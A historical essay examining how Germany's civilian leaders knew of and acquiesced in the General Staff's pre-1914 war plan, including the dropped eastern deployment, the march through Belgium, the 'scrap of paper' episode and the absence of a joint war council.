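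Wilhelm II may have shown more interest in the direction of the war plan twenty years earlier. Wilhelm Dieckmann, a historian at the Reichsarchiv, worked between the wars with planning files that have since been lost. He concluded that the Kaiser was more responsible than Schlieffen for the turn to the west in the 1890s. In his account, the Kaiser wanted better relations with Russia and hoped that a smaller German threat in the east would help. Dieckmann inferred this motive from the Kaiser's diplomacy at the time. If Dieckmann was right, the Kaiser had once changed the direction of the war plan for the sake of foreign policy, and could have done so again if someone had put the choice to him.

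1914-1918-online argues that Germany's political leaders explicitly approved the army's operational planning and so submitted to the soldiers voluntarily. The ministers' own statements show that they knew the general scheme and give no sign that they opposed it. The argument is harder to apply to the eastern deployment, because a staff needs no one's approval to stop renewing a plan. The civilians were at fault for not asking each year which wars the army was ready to fight.

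### What the cancellation changed

From April 1913, the German army had current orders for only one deployment, which began with an attack on France. If Austria-Hungary and Russia went to war over the Balkans, Germany could still refuse to support Austria-Hungary, or delay mobilising while diplomats negotiated. But unless the staff improvised, it could no longer mobilise against Russia without attacking France.

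The army had kept more options for a war in the west. The orders for 1913–14 gave one army, the Eighth, the "difficult task" of protecting the eastern provinces and supporting the Austro-Hungarian offensive. They also raised the question of where in the west this army should go if it was not needed against Russia. The General Staff had therefore considered what to do if Russia stayed out of a war with France, but it no longer prepared for a war against Russia alone.

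Moltke intended the Eighth Army to do more than hold its positions. 1914-1918-online describes its task as an active defence, and in August 1914 Moltke had a message sent to Waldersee, by then serving in the east, that if the Russians came he wanted "no defensive, but offensive, offensive, offensive". With ten divisions, the army could hope to defeat Russian forces that entered East Prussia, but it was far too small to carry out the main offensive that Moltke had cancelled.

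Admittedly, a war with Russia alone was already very unlikely. An eastern deployment would have ended in a German attack on Russia, which would probably have brought France in under the Franco-Russian military convention. France's obligation was less clear if Russia attacked Austria-Hungary first, which was a likely way for a Balkan quarrel to spread. Even then, France had good reason to join in, because a Russian defeat would leave it facing Germany without its main ally.

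Moltke would not have used the eastern deployment in a two-front war anyway. In January 1909, a few months before the plan appeared as Deployment II, he told the Austro-Hungarian chief of staff that in such a war he would advise the Kaiser to send most of the army against France first. The cancellation therefore mattered only if Russia was at war and France was neutral or undecided.

French neutrality was improbable, but it was the case in which diplomats had most to gain. With a current eastern plan, the chancellor could have asked France what it intended to do and waited for the answer while the army gathered against Russia. Without one, each day of waiting delayed the attack in the west and gave Russia more time to prepare. Keeping the plan would have given the Kaiser a prepared alternative to attacking France. If he had chosen it, France would have had to decide whether to fight before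 any German soldier entered Belgium, though it would probably still have joined the war before long.

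## What German civilians knew and accepted about invading Belgium

Moltke could let the eastern deployment lapse without consulting a minister. The march through Belgium was harder to treat as a purely military matter, because a breach of Belgian neutrality might bring Britain into the war. Between 1900 and 1914, at least two chancellors, a foreign secretary and the most influential official in the Foreign Office learned what the army intended, and none of them stopped it.

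The evidence for these exchanges is patchy. Allied bombing destroyed the army archive at Potsdam in the last days of the Second World War, and Ehlert and colleagues think that nobody can now be certain what Schlieffen proposed to the diplomats, or when. Officials had already withheld some papers for political reasons. In 1934 a retired general asked for Schlieffen's paper of December 1912 to be published, but Wolfgang Foerster of the Reichsarchiv refused because publication would damage Germany's position on war guilt. Historians therefore rely heavily on memoirs, whose authors often had reputations to defend.

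### The sounding of Holstein in 1900

Friedrich von Holstein, a senior counsellor in the Foreign Office, had great influence on German policy from Bismarck's fall in 1890 until 1906, though he never became a minister. In May 1900 Schlieffen approached him through Count Bogdan von Hutten-Czapski, an officer and politician with friends in both the army and the government. Hutten-Czapski wrote in his memoirs that Schlieffen told him Germany might be unable to let treaties restrict its operations in a war on two fronts, and wanted to know what Holstein thought.

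Holstein reportedly sat in silence for some time. He then answered that if the chief of the General Staff, especially an authority like Schlieffen, thought such a step necessary, diplomats had a duty to adapt to it and prepare for it as well as they could.

If he did say this, Holstein let Schlieffen decide whether the breach was necessary and gave the diplomats only the job of limiting the damage. He could have asked what Britain would do, or whether the army had another way into France. This deference predated Schlieffen's plan. Leo von Caprivi, a general who was chancellor from 1890 to 1894, had already said that every political issue could "be reduced in the end to a military factor". Klaus Hildebrand quotes the remark in his essay for Ehlert and colleagues.

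Hutten-Czapski's book came out in 1936, long after Schlieffen and Holstein had died. He had taken part in the conversation and had no obvious reason to invent it, but his exact wording is unreliable after 36 years, and the loss of Schlieffen's records removed the best means of checking it. The account is good enough to show that Holstein knew of the plan and did not object, but not that the government approved it, since Holstein had no authority to give that approval. Schlieffen had also consulted him in a way that produced no document for a chancellor to sign or reject.

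### Hohenlohe and Bülow

Prince Chlodwig zu Hohenlohe-Schillingsfürst, the chancellor at the time, was 81 and left office that October. Historians usually assume that he knew of Schlieffen's intention, because Hutten-Czapski was one of his confidants. This is a reasonable guess, but it doesn't show what Hohenlohe thought of the idea.

The case against his successor, Bernhard von Bülow, is stronger. Bülow was chancellor when the deployment directives for 1905–06 sent the army through Belgium and the Netherlands, and Schlieffen was writing to him about military affairs in those years. In his memoirs, the *Denkwürdigkeiten*, Bülow wrote that when King Leopold II of Belgium visited Berlin in January 1904, the Kaiser shocked him by saying that in a European war Belgium would have to be for Germany or against it. Bülow also recalled discussing a march through Belgium with Schlieffen, and said he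 had raised political objections and appealed to Bismarck's authority.

The editor of Bülow's memoirs admitted in his preface that Bülow had written some passages without documents in front of him. He still vouched for Bülow's memory because, when the missing letters and notes were later found, Bülow had often reproduced them almost word for word. This is some reason to trust his account of the letters, but much less reason to trust his account of a private conversation, which can't be checked against an original.

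Bülow also wanted readers to believe that he would have handled 1914 better than Bethmann Hollweg. His claim to have warned against the plan is therefore more suspect than his claim to have known of it, which he had little reason to invent. Even by his own account the warning led to nothing, and he stayed in office until 1909 with the march through Belgium still in the plan.

### Bethmann Hollweg's private assurance and Moltke's memorandum

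In 1911 a Dutch plan to fortify Flushing, at the mouth of the Scheldt, caused a controversy in which some newspapers asserted that Germany would violate Belgian neutrality in a war with France. The Belgian foreign ministry raised the matter directly with Bethmann Hollweg, who had been chancellor for about two years, and suggested that a declaration in the Reichstag would calm the public.

The chancellor replied through Flotow, the German minister in Brussels, that Germany had no intention of violating Belgian neutrality but that he would not say so publicly. If the French knew their northern side was safe, he said, they would concentrate all their forces in the east, which would weaken Germany's military position.

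The source for the exchange is a dispatch of 31 July 1914 in the Belgian Government's *Miscellaneous. No. 12 (1914)*, the English edition of its wartime collection of diplomatic papers. In it the foreign minister, Davignon, reported that his senior official had that morning reminded the new German minister, Below, of the exchange. The account is second-hand, written three years after the event and published by a country under invasion. But Below replied that he knew of the conversation and was certain German feelings had not changed.

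Bethmann Hollweg may have been telling the truth as he understood it in 1911. After the war he could not say when he had first learned of the deployment plan. But he kept quiet in public because he judged the Belgian request as a staff officer would have, by its effect on the distribution of French troops. He apparently gave that effect more weight than the trust of a neutral neighbour.

From December 1912 he could no longer claim not to know. Moltke's memorandum to him of 21 December stated plainly that an offensive against France would require breaching Belgian neutrality. Moltke gave the familiar reason that a frontal attack on the French fortresses would take too long. He warned that in Belgium the army would meet the British expeditionary force, and also the Belgian army unless Germany reached an agreement with Belgium.

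Moltke estimated that Germany would have 124 fewer battalions in the west than France and Britain. If Belgium joined them, its 68 battalions would widen the gap to 192. He also warned that Belgium was about to adopt a new army law that would raise its mobilised strength to 300,000 men.

Moltke's paper did not discuss the political consequences of invading Belgium. He already counted Britain among Germany's enemies, so he had no need to ask whether the invasion might bring it into the war. That question was one for the chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, who wanted better relations with Britain, but he is not known to have raised it. The form of the paper may have made the question easier to pass over. Moltke was asking for money and men, including at least three new army corps, and only a few sentences of his long argument for a larger army concerned Belgium. Bethmann Hollweg dealt with the request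 for troops, which he needed the Reichstag to approve, but he did not have to make any decision about the remarks on Belgium.

Moltke had mentioned one diplomatic option, seeking an agreement with Belgium. There is no sign that German diplomats tried this before Germany demanded free passage on 2 August 1914. On 31 July, Davignon told the French minister in Brussels that Belgium had every reason to expect the same respect for its neutrality from Germany as from France.

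The memorandum is much better evidence than the memoirs. Wegerer (1927), in *Das Französische Gelbbuch von 1914*, attributed it to Ludendorff and reprinted it from Ludendorff's 1919 pamphlet. Ludendorff wanted to show that a different version, published by the French government during the war, was a forgery. He was defending Germany's record, so he is unlikely to have invented the sentence about violating Belgian neutrality that appears in his own version.

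Ludendorff tried to soften this with a footnote, claiming that the General Staff had always spoken of breaching Belgian neutrality on the understanding that Belgium had arrangements with Germany's enemies, which would come to light in a war. The memorandum contains no such condition. Moltke's hope of an agreement with Belgium would also make little sense if he had thought that Belgium was already committed to the other side. Ludendorff is easier to believe when he writes in another note that Moltke had little confidence in Germany's diplomats and doubted that they would do the right thing at the critical moment.

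### Jagow's objection and his answer to the Reichstag committee

Gottlieb von Jagow became foreign secretary in January 1913. By his own later account, he learned of the plan soon afterwards and asked Moltke to have it reconsidered, because an invasion of Belgium would bring Britain into the war. Moltke replied that the army had to march through Belgium, and Jagow did not press the matter.

Jagow's request is the one clear case of a serving minister asking for a change, and the evidence for it is mainly his own account. The story is plausible, since the British reaction was the obvious objection and Jagow had just taken charge of foreign policy. If he dated the request correctly, he asked for an alternative in the same months that Moltke was letting the last existing alternative lapse, and nothing in his account suggests that Moltke told him this.

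On 29 April 1913, four weeks after the eastern deployment plan had expired, members of the Reichstag's budget committee asked Jagow about Belgium while discussing the new army bill. On 2 May Baron Beyens, the Belgian minister in Berlin, sent his government a report of the meeting based on the semi-official *Norddeutsche Allgemeine Zeitung*. The Belgian Government later published his report.

A Social Democrat said people in Belgium feared Germany would not respect their country's neutrality in a war with France. Mental Floss' *Austria-Hungary Mobilizes Against Montenegro* identifies him as Hugo Haase, though it places the exchange in the full Reichstag. Jagow answered that international conventions provided for Belgian neutrality and that "Germany is determined to respect those conventions". A second Social Democrat was not satisfied, but Jagow said he had nothing to add.

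After further questions, the war minister, Josias von Heeringen, said that the situation in the east justified the army bill and that Belgium played no part in the reasons for it. He added that Germany would "not lose sight of the fact" that treaties guaranteed Belgian neutrality. When a member of the Progressive Party raised Belgium again, Jagow repeated that his statement had been clear enough.

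Jagow's words are well attested. Beyens copied them within days from a newspaper close to the government, more than a year before anyone had a reason to use them as propaganda. On 1 May, within two days of the assurance, a New Zealand newspaper printed a telegram from Berlin reporting it (Marlborough Express, 1913, *France and Germany*).

Heeringen chose his words more carefully than Jagow did. He said only that Germany would not lose sight of the treaty, which did not rule out breaking it. But his remark about the east was misleading, because Moltke had asked for the three new corps to make an offensive in the west possible as well as to protect the east. Jagow promised on 29 April that Germany would respect the conventions. If the story that he had already asked Moltke to reconsider the plan is true, he did object to it, but he also deceived the committee, because he knew the army meant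 to break those conventions.

Jagow could hardly reveal a war plan to a room full of deputies, but he could have declined to discuss military questions, much as Bethmann Hollweg had declined to make a public statement in 1911. A refusal would have alarmed the Belgians and encouraged more questions. His assurance kept the plan secret but made the eventual breach of Belgian neutrality worse for Germany's reputation. Speaking to Below on 31 July 1914, the Belgian foreign ministry still cited Jagow's words as a reason for confidence.

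The deputies were the only people in Germany who asked about Belgium in front of witnesses and kept asking when the answer didn't satisfy them. According to the telegram, the committee still adopted the army increases.

### The admission of 4 August 1914

Bethmann Hollweg's attempt to secure British neutrality on the night of 29 July 1914 is strong contemporary evidence that the chancellor knew the outline of the war plan and was conducting diplomacy around it. He told the British ambassador, Sir Edward Goschen, that Germany would respect the neutrality of the Netherlands for as long as its enemies did. He made no such promise about Belgium. He said he did not know what operations French action might force on Germany, but that Belgium would keep its integrity after the war if it did not take sides against Germany. The difference between the two promises matches the plan in force, in which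 Moltke had spared the Netherlands but kept the march through Belgium.

On 4 August the chancellor explained the invasion to the Reichstag. The Spectator (1914) reprinted the main passage from *The Times*. The chancellor said that Germany was in a state of necessity, and "necessity knows no law". German troops had occupied Luxembourg and were "perhaps" already on Belgian soil, which he said was contrary to international law. The magazine's editor added that the chancellor knew the invasion of Belgium had begun that morning. According to the chancellor, France had promised to respect Belgian neutrality as long as its opponent did, but Germany knew that the French stood ready to invade, and "France could wait, but we could not wait."

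The chancellor admitted that Germany was doing wrong and promised to make the wrong good once the army had reached its goal. Beyens reported the speech to Brussels, and the Belgian Government listed it among its documents as an admission of injustice. The speech is very strong evidence because the chancellor gave it in public to the whole parliament.

His excuse was weaker than his admission, because Moltke's memorandum had not made the march depend on a French move. Jagow did not rely on one either when he defended the invasion in private on the day of the speech. *Sir E. Goschen's Dispatch* reports that Jagow repeated the army's case that Germany had to enter France by the quickest and easiest way and strike a decisive blow before the Russians could bring up their troops.

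Foreign Secretary Jagow, who said he had once asked for another plan, had feared that invading Belgium would bring Britain into the war. He was now defending the invasion plan to the British ambassador. He also had to face Beyens, the Belgian minister in Berlin, who told his government in *Belgian Report on German Ultimatum of 2 August 1914* that he had resolved to demand an explanation from Jagow that morning.

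The "necessity" Bethmann Hollweg claimed on 4 August was real in one sense, since the army had no other current plan. But he presented the invasion as an emergency measure, although the General Staff had prepared it for years and he had known since 1912 at the latest that this situation would arise if war came.

### The "scrap of paper"

Britain demanded an assurance that Germany would drop its demand on Belgium and respect Belgian neutrality. *Weltkrieg und Zusammenbruch* (1931) includes the end of the British note, which called for an immediate reply. When Jagow could not give the assurance, Goschen went to see the chancellor on the evening of 4 August.

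In his dispatch Goschen described Bethmann Hollweg as very agitated. The chancellor at once began a harangue of about twenty minutes. He called Britain's step terrible and said it was going to make war on a kindred nation that wanted only to be its friend, all for the word "neutrality", which nations had so often disregarded in wartime, "just for a scrap of paper". He complained that the policy to which he had devoted himself since taking office had collapsed like a house of cards. When he argued that the advance through Belgium was a matter of life and death for Germany, Goschen replied that it was a matter of life and death for Britain's honour that Britain keep its word.

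The phrase soon became famous, and Allied propagandists used it throughout the war. Other versions appeared almost at once. *A Scrap of Paper*, a London telegram printed in a New Zealand newspaper in August 1914, worded the remark as a question: "Why should you make war upon us for a scrap of paper?" It also included a neat reply from Goschen, whom it called Sir William, about the importance that England attached to that scrap. The telegram was based on talk in diplomatic circles, so it is poor evidence for anybody's exact words.

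Bethmann Hollweg never denied using the phrase "scrap of paper", but he explained it in two different ways. In a wartime interview, reproduced in *The Scrap of Paper, 4 August 1914*, he said he had meant that the treaty was only a scrap of paper to Britain, which was really fighting for its own interests. In his memoirs he said he had meant that the treaty of neutrality was only a scrap of paper compared with the frightful results of a war between Germany and Britain. In the same passage, printed in English in *The "Scrap of Paper"* (*Dominion*, 1919), he conceded that the expression may have been a slip and said that his blood had boiled at Goschen's constant emphasis on Belgium.

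He also complained that Goschen had asked for a private talk and then reported it officially. He wrote that Goschen had left out of his report that he burst into tears at the end and asked to stay in the antechamber for a while so that the chancellery staff would not see him in that condition.

The dispute over Bethmann Hollweg's "scrap of paper" remark revived in the 1920s. After Goschen's death, a reader asked which language he and Bethmann Hollweg had used, and The Spectator's *A Scrap of Paper* (1924) answered that Goschen had told a French historian the whole conversation was in English. If so, Goschen did not create the phrase by translating a milder German one, but Bethmann Hollweg, very upset and speaking a foreign language, may have been blunter than he would have been in German. T. G. Otte re-examined the interview in *A "German Paperchase"* (2007), using contemporary papers and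 the later controversy, and concluded that the remark contains certain elements of "myth".

Whatever wartime propagandists added, both men agreed that the chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, called the Belgian treaty a "scrap of paper", but they differed over what he meant. In Goschen's report he belittled the treaty itself, while in his own memoirs he belittled it only in comparison with a great war. Goschen's version partly makes that comparison too, since it contrasts the scrap of paper with a war between kindred nations. Goschen's dispatch is more trustworthy on the wording, because he wrote it within days and Bethmann Hollweg wrote years later, when the phrase was already attached to his name. The memoirs may still be right about the tone. A few hours earlier the chancellor had told the Reichstag that the invasion was wrong, and he would hardly have done so if he had thought the treaty worthless.

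### Shut out, or deferring to experts?

One defence of the civilians is that the army told them little. The chancellor received a few sentences on Belgium in a paper about recruits. No one asked him to approve the route, and he appears to have learned of the Liège coup only at the end of July 1914. He could therefore know for years that the army would enter Belgium without knowing that it had to do so within days of mobilisation. The Reichstag has a complete defence, because ministers misled it when it asked.

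The ministers could plead ignorance only of the plan's details. They could see the political question once they knew that the plan would break a treaty Britain had also guaranteed. Jagow did see it, if his account is true, and Bülow claimed that he had too.

Bethmann Hollweg explained in his memoirs that a military layman could not presume to judge what was militarily possible, let alone what was necessary. He argued similarly to a Reichstag deputy in February 1918, in a conversation that Ehlert and colleagues quote. The soldiers had said that Germany could still fight without defeat in 1914 but not two years later, he told the deputy, adding, "Oh, those military people!" He was blaming the generals but also admitting that he had taken their word.

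These documents do not fully support the claim by 1914-1918-online that the political leaders "explicitly" approved the plan. Holstein's reply comes closest, but it was an official's private opinion. It is more accurate to say that the chancellors acquiesced. Gerhard Ritter, who published the Schlieffen memorandum in 1956, nevertheless held the political leadership fully responsible for accepting such a plan without objection.

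In *Plans of Attack*, his 1958 Spectator review of Ritter's book, Desmond Williams suggested another reason for the civilians' silence. He argued that the Germans invaded Belgium because they were already convinced that Britain would not stay neutral, and that if this was a mistake, the diplomats had made it. This fits Moltke, who had counted the British as enemies in 1912, but not Bethmann Hollweg, who was still bidding for British neutrality on 29 July 1914 and was distraught when he lost it.

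In Williams's summary of Ritter, the French government and the British general Sir Henry Wilson also considered entering Belgium first, but the idea failed mainly because of the attitude of Britain's political leaders. Crossing Belgium had military appeal for both sides, but France needed British help and so could not ignore British opinion. Germany had just as much reason to care about it. Jagow made that argument to Moltke, whose plan it was, and accepted his answer. Only the Kaiser could have ordered the General Staff to prepare a different plan, and there is no sign that Jagow or Bethmann Hollweg ever asked him to.

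## No institution to weigh war plans against policy

Germany had no committee of ministers, generals and admirals to which Jagow could take his objection to the march through Belgium. According to 1914-1918-online, nobody but the Kaiser coordinated the military, political and economic sides of a war, and he was not capable of doing it well.

In the second part of his memoirs, *Betrachtungen zum Weltkriege* (1921), published after his death, Bethmann Hollweg wrote that the political leadership had no part in drawing up the campaign plan, in the later changes to Schlieffen's version, or in the army's departures from it in the field. He added that during his whole time in office, no war council of any kind had met in which politicians intervened in the military debate.

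The verb he used, *eingemischt*, can also mean "meddled". Many German officers blamed the civilians for losing the war, so he had an interest in showing that he had never got in the army's way. In the same passage he insisted that politics had never hindered an operation. But his admission that he had no say in the plan his diplomacy had to follow is credible, because a former chancellor gained little by making it.

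### The army and the navy

In 1889 the Kaiser deliberately divided the leadership of the navy, replacing its single authority with a high command, an Imperial Navy Office for administration, and a Naval Cabinet modelled on the army's Military Cabinet. Mombauer cites the historian Jörg-Uwe Fischer's view that the Kaiser wanted no powerful admiral between himself and his fleet. The army and navy competed for money and his favour, and he encouraged the rivalry.

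The two services did exchange officers. Ludendorff spent almost four months with the navy and its staff, and Groener served for several weeks on a warship. A naval officer, Baron von Keyserlingk, joined the deployment section of the General Staff, where his army colleagues told him that the navy lacked offensive spirit despite its large budget. He concluded in a memorandum that Schlieffen's insistence on attacking, even with the weaker force, had impaired the General Staff's judgement. The war plan needed this kind of outside criticism, but the General Staff did not have to answer it.

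The lack of joint planning mattered most in dealing with the British army, which Moltke expected to meet in Belgium after it crossed the Channel. A joint staff would surely have asked whether the fleet could stop or delay the crossing. 1914-1918-online reports that the Germans gave no thought to how the army and navy would work together, and did not plan for the fleet to give the land campaign any significant help.

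The navy's plan was also out of date by 1914. Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the Navy Office, had prepared for one decisive battle near the island of Heligoland, because he expected the British to blockade the German coast at close range. In 1912 the British Admiralty began planning to blockade Germany from the Channel and the waters off Scotland instead. In a war game the next year, the head of Germany's Admiralty Staff, Hugo von Pohl, tested an attack in British waters and lost the entire German fleet, but nobody produced another plan.

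Bethmann Hollweg knew only the outline of the navy's intentions. The fleet was to wear the British down in small actions until the odds were more even, and then fight at full strength. He thought some naval officers had probably wanted to attack at once in 1914, but nobody told him of any request to the Kaiser for permission.

### The meeting of 8 December 1912

The closest thing to a joint war council in these years met at the Berlin palace on a Sunday morning during the First Balkan War. A few days earlier, Bethmann Hollweg had supported Austria-Hungary in a Reichstag speech. The British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, responded on 4 December by warning the German ambassador, Prince Lichnowsky, that Russia would fight if Austria-Hungary attacked Serbia, according to *Beginning the Great War* (Cambridge University Press, 2014). Another British minister, Lord Haldane, told Lichnowsky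 that Britain would help France if Germany attacked it. Lichnowsky's report of this reached the Kaiser, who summoned his advisers for eleven o'clock.

He called in Moltke, Tirpitz, Vice Admiral August von Heeringen, who was then chief of the Admiralty Staff, and Admiral Georg Alexander von Müller, head of the Naval Cabinet. The chancellor and the foreign secretary were not there, and neither was the war minister, who was Heeringen's brother. 1914-1918-online's *Bethmann Hollweg, Theobald von* (2016) notes that the Kaiser often left the chancellor out of decisions. (It links the meeting to the Second Balkan War, which did not begin until June 1913.)

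Müller's diary account is available in English as *The "War Council" (December 1912)*. The Kaiser welcomed the news from London because it removed any doubt about where Britain stood. He said that Austria-Hungary had to deal firmly with the Serbs, and that if Russia supported them, war would be unavoidable for Germany too. If Bulgaria, Romania and perhaps Turkey joined Austria-Hungary, Germany could use its full strength against France. He wanted submarines to attack British troop transports in the Scheldt or near Dunkirk, and mines in the Thames. He also told Tirpitz to build more submarines quickly.

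Moltke said, "I consider a war inevitable—the sooner, the better", but wanted the press to prepare the public for a war against Russia. The Kaiser agreed and asked Tirpitz to use his press contacts. Tirpitz said the navy would prefer to put off a major war for a year and a half. Moltke replied that the navy would not be ready then either, while the army's position would worsen because Germany's opponents could arm faster.

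Historians have argued about this entry for decades. John Röhl begins *Dress rehearsal in December* (2015) by remarking that few documents on Imperial Germany have caused such a stir. Those who think Germany planned a war of aggression point out that Tirpitz's year and a half ended in June 1914. *Beginning the Great War* presents the meeting as one that made a real decision, in which the Kaiser and his officers withdrew support already promised to Vienna.

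Müller thought the meeting had "almost no results", or roughly "pretty much nil" in the German text, *Der Kriegsrat (Dezember 1912)*. He complained that Moltke wanted war soon but did not draw the logical conclusion and propose an ultimatum to Russia or France that would start the war with right on Germany's side. Müller wrote this privately, so he had little reason to play down a decision. He may have meant only that the meeting did not lead to immediate war. But he recorded no ruling by the Kaiser on the delay that Tirpitz wanted and Moltke opposed, and no decision to withdraw support from Vienna. Although the entry is good evidence that Moltke wanted war, it only weakly supports the claim that anyone set a date for it.

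One of the smaller matters the Kaiser settled that morning bore directly on diplomacy. Heeringen had recently raised the possibility of a war against Russia alone, and the Kaiser now ruled it out because of Haldane's warning. He was talking about the fleet's preparations, so he was hardly giving formal approval to end the eastern deployment. But Moltke was listening, and he was dropping that deployment from the army's plans at about the same time. No diplomat was present to ask whether a British promise to defend France meant that every war with Russia would also be a war with France.

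The follow-up was just as narrow, since Müller noted a recommendation for a conference of all the naval offices concerned but did not mention the army or the Foreign Office. That afternoon he wrote to the chancellor about influencing the press.

### What Moltke and Conrad promised each other

Germany also needed to coordinate its plans with Austria-Hungary, whose army was supposed to hold off the Russians while the Germans fought in France. In the spring of 1908, Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, the Austro-Hungarian chief of staff, wanted direct contact with Moltke, but the foreign minister, Alois von Aehrenthal, refused. Aehrenthal changed his mind that December, during the crisis over the annexation of Bosnia, and the two chiefs began exchanging letters in January 1909.

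Conrad mainly wanted to attack Italy, or failing that Serbia, and needed Germany to keep Russia away while he did it, as Kronenbitter shows in his essay in Ehlert and colleagues. Moltke offered him German backing for an attack on Serbia. Rauchensteiner (2014), in *The First World War*, calls this a decisive moment, because the alliance was now to take effect even if one partner was the aggressor. The two soldiers had gone well beyond the defensive treaty of 1879.

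In return Conrad accepted that Germany would attack France first. Austria-Hungary would have to hold the Russians for about forty days, with help from thirteen German infantry divisions in the east. Each chief then tried to get the other to attack. Moltke promised an advance against the Russian army on the Narew, and Conrad promised to push north towards it between the rivers Bug and Vistula.

Neither promise was reliable. Conrad intended his advance mainly to protect the flank of a larger attack further east, so it would have given the Germans very little help. In 1914 Moltke instructed his eastern army, which had ten divisions rather than thirteen, to tie down as many Russians as possible and to advance past Warsaw only if circumstances allowed.

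Blasius Schemua, who replaced Conrad for about a year from late 1911, pressed Moltke for a firm commitment. In May 1912 he wrote that he was relying on the Narew offensive and expected more than thirteen divisions. Moltke did not reply. That November, in Berlin, he told Schemua that he hoped to defeat France in four to five weeks and then send his surplus troops east. Schemua doubted this was long enough. Moltke then said he might be able to send extra divisions formed from replacements, though they would be ready somewhat later.

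Schemua was not entirely open either. He did not tell Berlin that his army might assemble further back, behind the San and Dniester rivers, if Russia mobilised first. Stone (1966), in *Moltke-Conrad*, mentions a sketch of such a position attached to one of the 1909 letters and says that Moltke disliked the idea. That may be why Schemua kept quiet about it.

The largest conflict concerned twelve Austro-Hungarian divisions that could go to either Serbia or Russia. Conrad had warned Moltke in 1909 that they might become tied down in Serbia, but the two men never agreed on a way to prevent it. During the July Crisis, Moltke was still pressing Conrad to turn against Russia. The two armies had no plan for a joint command in the east and had held no combined exercises. According to Rauchensteiner, Vienna knew less about how the German army would organise for war than it knew about its likely enemies.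 A German general later recalled that his countrymen were surprised to find that some Austrians did not speak German.

Aehrenthal and Bülow had arranged this correspondence, and according to notes on the letters, the emperors and the foreign ministries saw them. Bülow therefore had access to written evidence in 1909 that Germany would attack France first, though Moltke did not reveal his detailed plans for the west. Stone doubts that the ministers paid much attention. Many of Conrad's remarks flatly contradicted Austro-Hungarian foreign policy, yet Stone found no sign that Aehrenthal objected and suspects that he stopped reading the letters. Stone assumes that the Germans read more carefully but were more easily intimidated by soldiers.

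### Economic preparation

Responsibility for the wartime economy was even more scattered. The War Ministry bought the army's supplies, the Imperial Office of the Interior dealt with trade and industry, and the Treasury controlled the money. Around the end of 1912 the Office of the Interior set up a standing commission on economic mobilisation, which brought together officials from these departments and later consulted businessmen and farmers.

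The commission could study a problem and recommend a solution, but it could not spend money or give orders to a ministry. A proposal to stockpile food failed if the Treasury would not pay for it. The commission also had no part in the war plan, so it could not ask Moltke how long the fighting might last and then make the other departments prepare for a war of that length. 1914-1918-online contrasts the care that went into the deployment with the "glaring flaws" in economic planning, and attributes both these flaws and the separation of the services largely to the constitution.

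### Councils in London, Paris and Vienna

Britain had the kind of body that Germany lacked, the Committee of Imperial Defence. Founded in 1902, it brought ministers together with senior soldiers and sailors under the prime minister. It could only advise, but it had a permanent secretariat. Its staff compiled a War Book, which listed what each government department had to do when war broke out.

Its best-known meeting took place on 23 August 1911, during the Moroccan crisis. General Sir Henry Wilson explained the army's plan to send six divisions to fight beside the French. Admiral Sir Arthur Wilson then proposed landing troops on the German coast, which the generals thought hopeless. The ministers saw that the two services were preparing for different wars. The prime minister, H. H. Asquith, soon put Winston Churchill in charge of the Admiralty and told him to create a proper naval staff.

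But this review was incomplete. Asquith had left out several ministers who were likely to object, and the committee never formally chose between the plans. After the excluded ministers found out, the cabinet ruled in November that no talks with a foreign general staff could commit Britain without cabinet approval. The army still kept preparing to go to France. On 5 August 1914, with Britain already at war, ministers and generals were still discussing where to send the army.

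The French case is closer to the German one, because it concerned an invasion of Belgium. Joseph Joffre, who became chief of the French general staff in 1911, thought Belgium was the best place to fight a decisive battle and wanted permission to enter it first. In January 1912 a French defence council agreed that the army could enter Belgium only after the Germans had. Raymond Poincaré became prime minister a few days later, and his government refused Joffre's request for more freedom. French politicians feared that if France invaded first, Belgium would side with Germany and Britain would not send its army.

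The French examined the rest of Joffre's plan much less closely. His Plan XVII, adopted in 1913, covered the mobilisation and assembly of the armies and left most of what followed to him. He placed troops near the Belgian border and did not tell the government everything he intended. In 1911 General Victor Michel had correctly warned that the main German attack would come through central Belgium, but another French council rejected his warning and he lost his post.

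Austria-Hungary had a body for coordinating policy, the Common Council of Ministers, and in a crisis the war minister and the chief of staff told it about parts of the deployment. Kronenbitter found no evidence that the council controlled the war plans. Only the Hungarian prime minister, István Tisza, showed any intention of examining them, in 1913–14. Emperor Franz Joseph preferred to keep civil and military business apart.

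### Would a council in Berlin have changed the plan?

These cases suggest that a council is useful mainly for showing ministers that their advisers disagree. It does not make ministers overrule a general. Poincaré's government could stop Joffre because it had authority over him and believed that France would need British help. The German chancellor had no such authority over Moltke, and a council, probably chaired by the Kaiser, would not have given him any.

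A German council would also have been made up of the men who had already accepted the march through Belgium. Desmond Williams, in The Spectator, called German politicians weak and said they believed that military considerations also came first in British and French diplomacy. Ministers who believed this would have been unlikely to oppose Moltke in a meeting when they had not done so in private, so the route through Belgium would probably have survived.

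A council might have had more effect on matters the civilians had never been told about, and so had never accepted. For example, Stone writes that Moltke assumed Britain would fight beside France, while the German military attaché in Vienna told Conrad that Germany's statesmen did not expect Britain to enter until the war had lasted two years. The attaché may have exaggerated, but Bethmann Hollweg was still trying to bargain for British neutrality in July 1914. If he and Moltke had regularly discussed the plan in front of other ministers, they could hardly have avoided the question of British entry.

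At a yearly council, Moltke would have had to say which wars the army could still fight. Bethmann Hollweg could then have asked him to keep the eastern deployment timetable up to date, which would not have weakened the attack on France. The Liège coup would have been harder to give up, but the chancellor would at least have known of it well before the crisis.

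## Expecting a long war while planning a short one

A council in Berlin could also have asked Moltke how long he expected the war to last. His plan rested on the short-war assumption, the belief that armies would decide a European war within weeks or months. Moltke did not fully share that belief, and had predicted a long and exhausting war even before he became chief of the General Staff.

### Moltke the Elder's warning and Schlieffen's argument

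Moltke the Elder publicly rejected the short-war assumption on 14 May 1890, when he spoke in the Reichstag in support of a bill to enlarge the army. He was 89 and had retired from the General Staff. He said the great powers were so heavily armed that one or two campaigns could not defeat any of them completely enough to make it accept hard terms, and that a beaten power might be ready to fight again after a year or so. "It may be a Seven Years' War, it may be a Thirty Years' War," he warned, in the translation The Spectator printed that week in *Two Speeches in the Reichstag*.

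The magazine's writer called this the most appalling prediction yet about the next war, because many people had come to hope that wars between whole nations would at least be short. Moltke the Elder's only remedy was thorough preparation, with more money and another 18,000 recruits a year. A newspaper report in Papers Past, New Zealand's online newspaper archive, repeated the opinion that his speech had secured the bill's passage.

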